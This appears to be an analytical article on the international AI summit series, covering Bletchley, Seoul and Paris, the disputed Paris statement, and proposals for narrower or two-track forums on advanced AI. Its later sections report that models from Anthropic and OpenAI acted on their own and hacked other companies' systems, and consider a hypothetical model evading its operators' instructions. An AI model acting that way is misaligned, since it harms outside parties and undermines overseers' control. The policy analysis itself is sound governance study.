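# The debate over the purpose of the AI summit series after Paris, 2025

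## What the first summits produced and what changed in Paris

The AI summit series consists of international meetings on artificial intelligence, each hosted by one or more national governments. The first was at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva is due to host the next in June 2027. The first two summits dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. In Paris, the French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, culture, investment and energy use, and gave safety little attention. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the closing statement. Commentators have since argued about whether the series lost its purpose in Paris, what that purpose had been, and what sort of meeting should now deal with the riskiest systems.

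### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government capped the first summit at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The main product was the Bletchley Declaration, agreed to by the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower ones with harmful capabilities, that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The signatories thought such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend, and were especially worried about cybersecurity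 and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies in each country to address them, including tests for dangerous capabilities. They expected to continue this work partly through "future international AI Safety Summits".

A good part of the declaration, though, concerns other matters, including bias, privacy, public services, the digital divide and help for developing countries. The wider agenda was therefore there from the start, and the later dispute is about how much weight each subject should get.

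China's place at Bletchley was somewhat unclear. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary published by the University of Southampton, reports that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended the closed-door leaders' meetings on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. Yet the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that day's session about testing models, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten technology companies, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU, already a smaller group within the summit at Bletchley, later issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

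Two other results of Bletchley continued after the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, was to lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. This became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. Britain had also founded the first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their safety. Other governments then founded their own, and in November 2024 the institutes formed an international network.

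South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly by video link. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), described the summit's themes as safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the agenda had begun to broaden before France took over. Two promises made in Seoul were due to be met by the Paris summit.

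In the first commitment, ministers agreed to work out thresholds for which capabilities of a model could pose severe risks, and at what point the risk would be severe if nobody took precautions. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society for discussion ahead of the French summit.

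The second promise came from sixteen companies, which signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework before the Paris summit explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models, unless it had already done so. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Samsung, and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations joined later, and the British government last updated its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to add names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

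### The Paris programme

France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France changed the name from the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 to the "AI Action Summit". In Caroli's reading, the hosts used "action" to mean getting AI adopted. The summit was also larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and around 100 side events over about ten days. The IEEE Computer Society describes a week that began with two days of science, continued with a cultural weekend and ended with the heads of government.

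The organisers divided the work into five streams, which Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) sets out:

- public interest AI, meaning open infrastructure for socially useful applications
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global AI governance

Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley, but in Paris it was part of one stream out of five. That stream, the fourth, aimed to build trust based on a scientific consensus about safety and security.

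Money drew much of the attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a European total of €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission was to add €50 billion. France also launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million to fund public goods such as open datasets and tools. A new Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

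Caroli gives the fullest account here of what became of the safety work that was due, though it is only one observer's. She found Bengio "omnipresent at the side events", where people discussed his report and the possible loss of human control over AI, but safety had nearly vanished from the official documents and the leaders' speeches. She writes, without giving a number, that many of the companies that had signed in Seoul met their commitment, but that none of them presented its framework at the summit. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. If she is right, the companies mostly kept their word and produced frameworks, but the summit failed to examine them.

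### What the Paris statement contains

The closing text, titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in the Élysée's first English release, is short and non-binding. The signatories affirmed six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; sustainability; and international coordination. The concrete steps were fewer: nine founding countries launched a platform for public interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

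The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The statement does not mention advanced AI as a category, misuse, loss of control, biotechnology, the safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report. It also omits the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, pointed out this omission on the basis of a draft. The statement's list of coming events, which runs from a summit in Kigali to the World AI Conference, includes no further meeting of the series. The French presidency announced separately that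 India would host the next one.

A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That limit cannot explain the gaps, since the Bletchley summit took the same approach and still addressed cyberattacks and biological risks.

Reports of how many signed the declaration range from 57 to 61, mostly because they count different things. The Élysée's first English list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, which leaves 57, the figure in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. That list also includes 15 organisations, among them the UN, the European Commission and the company Hugging Face. The corrected list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), drops the second Estonia, adds Cambodia and keeps only two organisations, the EU and the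 African Union Commission. The English copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) matches it. The best count is therefore 58 countries and 60 signatories. Many news reports mistakenly give 60 countries, and Caroli's figure of 61 matches neither official list.

The Seoul summit produced two statements with different levels of support. The leaders' declaration had 11 parties, while 27 countries and the EU supported a ministerial statement on the second day. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Caroli compares the 11 with the 29 signatories at Bletchley, which makes support appear to have collapsed at Seoul.

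| Text | Countries | Other signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | EU | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | no | no | yes |

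### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The statement's wording was settled before the leaders arrived. The draft that Transformer published, dated 30 January, is almost word for word the final text, so any objections London and Washington raised in the last days changed little. By the evening of 6 February, all EU member states had voted for the Union to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

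A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government "agreed with much" of the declaration but did not sign because it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address the "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The government had signed other Paris agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later, Baroness Twycross, a minister, gave the same explanation in nearly the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied following the Americans. The prime minister's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to a Guardian article that the Irish Examiner ran as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

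Anonymous sources gave other reasons for Britain's refusal to sign. Someone close to the government called the wording "too restrictive" in the Financial Times report *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the text did too little. A British government source told Reuters, according to PYMNTS, that Britain had been unable to amend specific language. Others guessed that Britain simply did not want to oppose Washington; heise's *AI summit in Paris* relays such reports without naming a source. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The official reason fits the text, which contains little on security, but the public record does not show whether it was the deciding one.

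Washington declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette noted, but Vice President JD Vance gave a speech on the summit's second day. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, and he went on to argue that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance's argument had four parts. First, he said the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. Second, he warned that heavy regulation "could kill a transformative industry" in its early days. He attacked the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, saying that both imposed unacceptable costs on small companies and that the Digital Services Act also policed opinion. Third, he said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and must not be used for censorship. Fourth, he said it should make workers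 more productive instead of replacing them. Vance also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, while China's vice-premier sat a few yards away. Macron answered in the closing address, after Vance had left. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Macron also wanted less red tape but thought that people would reject AI they could not trust, and that trust required rules.

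Much of this was about European law, and the Paris statement imposes no regulation on anyone. Only second-hand reports describe the American objections to the text itself, but they agree fairly well. The Times reported that US negotiators had pushed to remove the language on inclusive and sustainable AI and on international frameworks. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that the passages on multilateralism had put the Americans off. Transformer had predicted trouble over "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" from the draft alone.

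None of these reports mentions an American objection to a pledge on advanced AI, and the draft contained almost no such pledges. The French hosts had left out most of the Bletchley agenda, but the United States still did not sign, apparently because of the material that replaced it. Vance's opening lines suggest that the United States would not have welcomed a text about catastrophic risk either.

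## Whether the series lost its purpose in Paris

Much of the argument after Paris was between people who wanted different things from the summits. "Purpose" had at least four meanings:

- agreement among governments that advanced AI carries severe risks, and on how to deal with them
- concrete commitments from companies and states, with a later check on whether they kept them
- a voice for countries and publics outside the leading AI powers
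- a standing forum that governments can turn to in a crisis

The crisis forum is the least demanding of these. An unnamed governance expert described it in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the New Delhi summit of February 2026. If something bad happened around 2029 and everybody agreed to meet, the expert said, "we'll be very grateful to have a summit series at that point". A summit that achieves nothing still meets this standard if another one follows.

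The chief executive of Anthropic, three Oxford academics and the director of an index on responsible AI all said that the Paris summit was a missed opportunity, though they had different opportunities in mind.

### The charge

The critics' case has three premises: the series existed to get governments to agree on severe risks and to secure commitments, Paris dropped both aims, and no other forum serves them. If another forum did serve them, the loss would be fairly small, since the work could move there.

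The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gives the fullest version of this argument in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He lists three ambitions that began at Bletchley: to put the science of risks from advanced AI on a firmer footing, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on risks that cross borders. The UN, the OECD and the G20 already dealt with wider social questions, so the series filled a gap. In Paris, he writes, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and organisations hurriedly booked hotels around the city for the presentations on security threats and company frameworks.

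Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* is harsher and blames Macron for turning a safety summit into a showcase for French technology companies. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". A year later, in New Delhi, he accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives, Fortune (2026) reported. Russell objects to what governments fail to do at home as well as at summits, so a better statement in Paris would have addressed only a small part of his complaint.

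Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet are more hopeful in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They agree that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies and sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, and that banners in the hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". But they also saw good research at the side events and promising drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Even Britain's refusal to sign the declaration gave them hope, because the government had complained that it was too weak on global governance and national security, and was still funding the AI Security Institute. They thought Britain might be willing to defend the Bletchley legacy.

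In a statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who runs the company, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to prioritize keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, the security risks of AI, and the economic disruption it may cause. Only the security risks clearly belong to the Bletchley agenda. Keeping democracies ahead conflicts with it somewhat, since China's participation was much of what made Bletchley unusual. Anthropic is also one of the companies that the summits were meant to hold to their promises, though Amodei did ask governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans.

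### Were severe risks the purpose?

The series never had a charter, and its purpose was unsettled before Paris, which weakens the claim that it lost its purpose there. Before that summit, *The AI Summit Series*, by the British research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), still treated the series' distinct focus as an open question and noted that nobody had announced plans for the series after February 2025. The results of the first two summits support the critics, however. The agendas were broad from the start, but every result GovAI lists concerns safety, and nearly everything that lasted was about severe risks.

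The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green accepted this history, but in *The Paris AI Summit* they welcomed the shift from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats towards sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work. They thought the summit missed a different opportunity, because the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. They also think that making AI good for workers takes antitrust enforcement and strong unions, and that safety is the wrong heading for regulating all of this. They refer to the "supposed existential threat" without arguing that it is unlikely, so they give readers who take the threat seriously no reason to change their minds.

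Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" because over two years "the worst has not come true". This is weak evidence about a risk that grows as models become more capable, since it mostly reflects the models of those two years. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in the major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks for them without human guidance. Cybersecurity was one of the two areas that most worried the governments at Bletchley.

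The better defence of Paris is its longer guest list. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sees it as an attempt to answer the criticism that the Global South's presence at Bletchley was "symbolic at best". The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, called the statement "a positive and inclusive signal", though its representative sat on the summit's steering committee and so was not a neutral judge. Even so, the Partnership asked what role later summits should play.

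Some of the people the wider agenda was supposed to serve were less impressed. Nicolás Grossman, who directs the Global Index on Responsible AI, said in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that the summit had missed the chance to address the deep inequalities AI contributes to. In the same article, Faisal Lalani credited the hosts with including countries from the Global South but wanted proportional representation and more commitments initiated by those countries. The Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC found the summit's statement vague and saw no real commitment to the Global South. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who were delegates in Paris from the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the technology industry, supported the public-interest aim but feared that the AI race would overshadow it. Müller and Spielkamp gave the summit the clearest credit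 in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, where they thought that the debate about AI's own sustainability had entered international politics for good.

More countries got a seat in Paris, but it is much less clear what they gained from it. Including them also did not require dropping safety. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a nonprofit working on AI governance, told Transformer that the AI safety field's failure to bring in the Global South was "a flaw". The complaint is about those countries being left out of AI safety, not about the focus on safety.

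### Applying GovAI's three tests

A fair way to judge the second premise is by a standard set before the summit. About three weeks beforehand, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a post on GovAI's blog by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, proposed three tests: whether Paris secured the future of the series, engaged the United States and China at a senior level, and showed progress on past commitments.

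Dennis and colleagues thought settling the future of the series was perhaps the most important goal. They wanted a regular schedule, hosts chosen two summits ahead, and a clear scope, for which the safety of advanced AI seemed the natural choice. Paris settled only the next host, India. Knott wrote in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement "doesn't really ensure a succession of summits", and some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for the series to end, since the UN and other bodies could do the work.

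The series still survived Paris. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the series had hosts through 2028, though each host still sets its own agenda and the secretariat remains ad hoc. The summits have also become less frequent. Dennis and colleagues thought the earlier gap of six to nine months suited the pace of the technology, but New Delhi came a year after Paris, and Geneva is due sixteen months after New Delhi. Paris failed on scope, but anyone who mainly wants a crisis forum can consider the series' record adequate.

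The United States and China both sent very senior people, an American vice president and a Chinese vice-premier. GovAI had also hoped that each would renew its commitments. China signed in Paris after staying off the Seoul leaders' declaration, but the Paris text contained almost nothing about severe risks, so the signature shows little about what China would accept on that subject. The United States did not sign. Neither did Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey or the Philippines, according to the forecaster Wildeford in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. That leaves 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries as signatories.

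Dennis and colleagues also wanted Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks twenty signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none of the three is among them. Two smaller Chinese firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined, but neither had published a framework by late 2025.

It is also not certain that France alone dropped the subject of severe risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the statement should not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN, so France did not accept all of these demands. Existential risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January. But if The Times was right, a host determined to keep the Bletchley agenda might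 also have failed to get the United States to sign.

On past commitments, Dennis and colleagues asked for relatively little. They thought that locking in earlier promises might matter more than adding new ones, because demanding too much could drive away the new American administration. They wanted updates on the company frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes. The official programme left out the frameworks, the statement did not mention the report or the institutes, and the governments' own promise to set risk thresholds lapsed.

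The companies did better than the summit. Wildeford, otherwise a harsh critic of Paris, applauded new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and credited the summits with a strong role in producing such commitments. The summit date had apparently been enough to get several companies to put a policy in writing, but the policies were uneven. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each signatory against every part of the Seoul promise and found that most had not fully met it, including Meta and xAI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the group's totals as six firms that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. Wildeford was counting companies that had a policy, whereas the Midas Project checked whether the policy contained what the company had promised. Both found nothing adequate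 from Mistral, the French company that the summit had heavily promoted.

The Paris summit kept the series going and drew both the United States and China, but it failed GovAI's test on past commitments, which would have been the easiest to pass. A session for the companies and a sentence about the report would have helped a lot.

### What continued without the summits

The critics' last premise, that no other forum does this work, has held up only in part. The three main products of Bletchley and Seoul all continued through 2026.

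The International AI Safety Report fared best. Bengio's team published its *Second Key Update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, in November 2025 and a full second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. The advisers give only technical feedback, and nominating one does not commit a government to anything. The report continues the scientific work, but it cannot replace an agreement such as the Bletchley Declaration. It is also not wholly independent of the summits, since the team timed it for the one in New Delhi. Bengio expected no treaties there, but told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that "international coordination can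 be informal".

Safety frameworks that companies once only promised to write are starting to be required by law. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous enough to need new safeguards, and eight gave conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories to the EU's code of practice are asked to define measurable levels of risk. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to write frameworks than they had in Seoul. But both texts let companies set their own thresholds, a job that ministers in Seoul had said governments would take on.

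The frameworks' content remains thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of companies and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every good practice already used by at least one of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave no company better than a B- for its framework. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no framework, seventeen months after the deadline. The institute is a campaigning organisation that had urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, and Russell is one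 of its seven reviewers, so its grades deserve some caution. The missing frameworks are easier to verify, and METR's list from late 2025 also has none for Mistral or Z.ai.

California and EU laws can make a company publish a framework, but they do not bring governments together to ask why a company has weakened one. A summit might have done so, and Dennis and colleagues had wanted the series to become the main place for that sort of public scrutiny.

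The safety institutes continued their technical work under a new name. When they formed their network in November 2024, they wanted it to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024). In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Dropping "safety" looks like a retreat, and much of the announcement is about public trust and adoption. But the network presented its first joint guidance at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks,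 make results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities. All ten founding members, which include the United States but not China, still belong.

In July 2026 the UN also opened a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to all 193 member states, with a report from a new scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that in the consultations beforehand, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN can give smaller countries a voice at least as well as the summits can, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the wider agenda was already covered elsewhere. But it is a less promising place for governments to agree on severe risks. The United States took part only at working level, and participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues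 summarise doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much of substance without US-Chinese cooperation on specific issues.

China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries have signed the founding agreement, none of them Western. GovAI researchers had warned that China does not regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate forums for global governance, and that the UN is poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. The summits were the only other forum in which the United States and China had both taken part from the start, and nothing has replaced them in that role.

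The idea of the summits as a crisis forum had a small test in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order its suspension on national security grounds. Other governments, many of them members of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, then sought assurances that they would keep their access to American models. The next AI summit was a year away, and because the series had only an ad hoc secretariat, it had no obvious way to call an earlier one.

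## Proposals for a narrower, two-track or separate forum

Before the Paris summit, researchers proposed giving the series a small permanent staff and regular meetings between summits. Their lead author, University of Oxford economist Lucia Velasco, had earlier argued in an article for GovAI that the series needed a subject of its own.

She argued that heads of government and company chiefs already had more meetings than they could attend, including the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and AI meetings at the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU. She expected them to skip a summit whose organisers could not explain what it added. She also argued that a broad agenda keeps leaders from going deeply into any one subject during a short visit, gives hosts with small budgets more to organise, and produces so many promises that they become hard to track. More meetings have been added since then. The UN's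 Global Dialogue brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

Velasco wanted a forum that deals mainly with advanced AI, gives companies and civil society a real role, and plans its agenda around the work of the AI safety institutes. She thought the promises companies made in Seoul could not have come from the G7 or G20, where governments dominate. The institutes could use the summits to agree on common tests and a research agenda, and perhaps later on a shared way to respond quickly to new risks. She also wanted three-to-five-year goals and working groups that carried over from one summit to the next.

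The crowded calendar shows that the series needs a speciality, but not which one. She chose advanced AI because no other major forum concentrated on it and most of the successes of the first two summits concerned it. Those were good reasons in early 2025, though the gap left by other forums has since narrowed.

### The two-track model

Velasco and 29 co-authors developed the idea in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, but it reached the preprint server arXiv only months later, so it is easy to mistake for a response to the summit. The 2026 article by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues has the same title.

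The memo's authors include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, as well as Bengio, researchers from GovAI and the Carnegie Endowment, and several Chinese scholars. Two authors work for Google DeepMind, one of the companies likely to get a seat under the plan. The memo has a disclaimer that its authors need not agree with every recommendation.

Velasco and colleagues compare three options for the scope of the summits:

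- **Advanced AI only**, as at Bletchley. This allows concentrated work on risks but can look too negative.
- **Advanced AI and its benefits**, roughly as in Seoul. This adds subjects such as scientific discovery and fair access.
- **Advanced AI and other AI topics**, as in the French programme. This brings in many more companies and old disputes, such as those over social media.

Their two-track model is similar to the middle option but divides it into two parts. Track 1 would deal with the safety and governance of advanced AI, and a core group of countries would run it. Track 2 would cover uses of advanced AI in the public interest and would be open to many more countries. Political declarations would concentrate on Track 1.

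A country could qualify for the core group through its AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its concentration of experts, or the regulation it has or is developing. The authors suggest fifteen countries and the EU: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are less clear about the role of the companies, which are members of the core group in one passage and only observers in another.

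The core group would also choose the hosts, two years ahead. Hosting would rotate among regions, with core members in each region bidding for it. The previous, current and next hosts would form a troika, an arrangement borrowed from the G20, and plan several summits together. A small staff would stay on from one summit to the next and work alongside each host's team. The proposal did not call for a full permanent secretariat yet, because it would be expensive and housing it in an existing organisation could cause distrust. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD.

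Leaders would meet once a year, less often than before. In between, ministers and technical experts from the core group would meet to check progress on earlier promises, discuss new scientific findings and prepare the next summit. This interim meeting is probably the most useful part of the plan, because it would have made someone responsible for following up on the thresholds promised in Seoul.

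### A separate channel or a new forum

In a RUSI commentary written just after Paris, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh expected people to try to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought this "would be a mistake" and preferred to leave the summits to other subjects. He argued that combining faster AI development, extreme risks and social inclusion in one meeting would confuse separate problems, set their supporters against each other and weaken the results for all of them.

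He wanted separate channels for security risks, with technical and security experts closely involved. The British and American institutes would start by testing models before release and helping companies improve their safeguards. Other allied countries could join later, perhaps through the network of institutes. He suggested using a go-between with China, such as Singapore, which had played that role on cybersecurity. Cooperation could begin with keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, because China, the United States and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than such groups.

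His political argument is that nothing works without the United States, and that Washington would accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more easily than society-wide rules. This is plausible, but the two-track model also has a narrow focus. The main difference is that Track 1 would still share a host, a venue and press coverage with the rest of the summit.

One weakness of Ó hÉigeartaigh's channel is that it starts with a network China does not belong to. Velasco and colleagues warned that relying heavily on the network could discourage countries outside it, including China. The same warning applies to Velasco's earlier wish to tie the summits closely to the institutes.

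Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also writing for RUSI, wanted to try the two-track model first and set up a new forum if it failed. They cited the 1955 Geneva conference as a precedent, where technical experts from different governments shared knowledge about civilian nuclear energy. They said the conference drew attention to nuclear safety and led to a lasting international forum in the middle of the Cold War.

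That precedent does not clearly favour a narrow agenda. Campos and Touzet think that discussing civilian benefits helped governments discuss the dangers, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh advises keeping the two apart. The conference supports sending scientists more than it supports limiting the subject. Governments controlled nuclear technology in 1955, but private companies develop today's most advanced AI, so a new forum would have to persuade those companies to attend.

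### A model that evades its instructions

The table shows how each of the three designs would handle a hypothetical report from a company that its new model is evading its operators' instructions. Something similar has already happened. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had acted on their own and hacked into other companies' systems, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The delays in the table are rough inferences from how often each group would meet.

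| Design | Who hears of it | Who can act | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track model | Core governments, including China, and the leading companies | The developer and its own government; the others can press for new commitments | Up to about six months, until the next core meeting |
| Separate security channel | The British or American institute, then allied institutes; China through a go-between | The developer and its own government, with technical help from the institute | Days or weeks, if the institute already has access to the model |
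| New technical forum | Scientists and officials from many countries | Nobody at the meeting; governments and companies can use the findings afterwards | Until the next conference |

The proposed forums differ in who would be told about a model and how soon, but hardly at all in who could stop it. Velasco and colleagues say explicitly that the summits are a place for dialogue and have no formal authority to make decisions, and the US government was able to suspend Fable 5 without a summit.

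All three designs also depend on the company to report problems, but none requires it to do so. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

An early warning is useful even to a country that cannot stop the model, because its developers can look for the same behaviour and its officials can check the systems most likely to be attacked. The separate channel would deliver such a warning fastest, but only the two-track model is designed to bring it directly to both Washington and Beijing.

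### Small or wide membership

Velasco used nearly the same case a year after Paris. She told Transformer that it would make no sense to discuss with every country a new model that "has shown signs of rogue behavior". She also asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development.

This is a good argument against holding such talks among a hundred countries, but it also counts against her own core group. By the same reasoning, the United States has little to gain from confiding in Italy or Spain and strong reasons not to tell China what the newest American models can do. The logical conclusion of the argument is that talks should be held privately between two rivals or not at all.

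The case for a narrower forum is more convincing for sensitive details than for warnings. A government can tell others that a type of model has started to evade its instructions without explaining how to build one. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued for sharing warnings widely, AsiaOne reported. He said that most knowledge about the safety of these models comes from their developers, but that the businesses and governments using them also run into serious failures and near misses. He proposed a trial in which interested countries agree on categories of incident and exchange reports securely, much as aviation authorities learn from near misses. A forum limited to the developers' home countries would miss many of those reports.

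The core group would leave out 13 of the 28 Bletchley countries, including every African and Latin American one. Kenya would be excluded even though it is a founding member of the network of safety institutes. The authors reply that these countries can take part in Track 2 and already have a voice in global institutions. But if Track 1 issues the declarations, Track 2 is mostly for discussion. All 28 countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, so the series' history does not show that 28 is too many. But a smaller group might be necessary for harder promises, such as the risk thresholds that ministers never set.

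The group would also select itself, because core members would review the entry criteria, choose the hosts, run the steering committee and propose guests for Track 2. The paper acknowledges that fair criteria are hard to agree on and that a few powerful states could dominate. Later events exposed another problem with its list. Switzerland is not on it, so it could not have bid for the 2027 summit, although the paper favours neutral venues. Norway and Finland, which brought leaders together over advanced AI in October 2026, are not on it either. The suggested criteria measure a country's resources but not its willingness to do the work.

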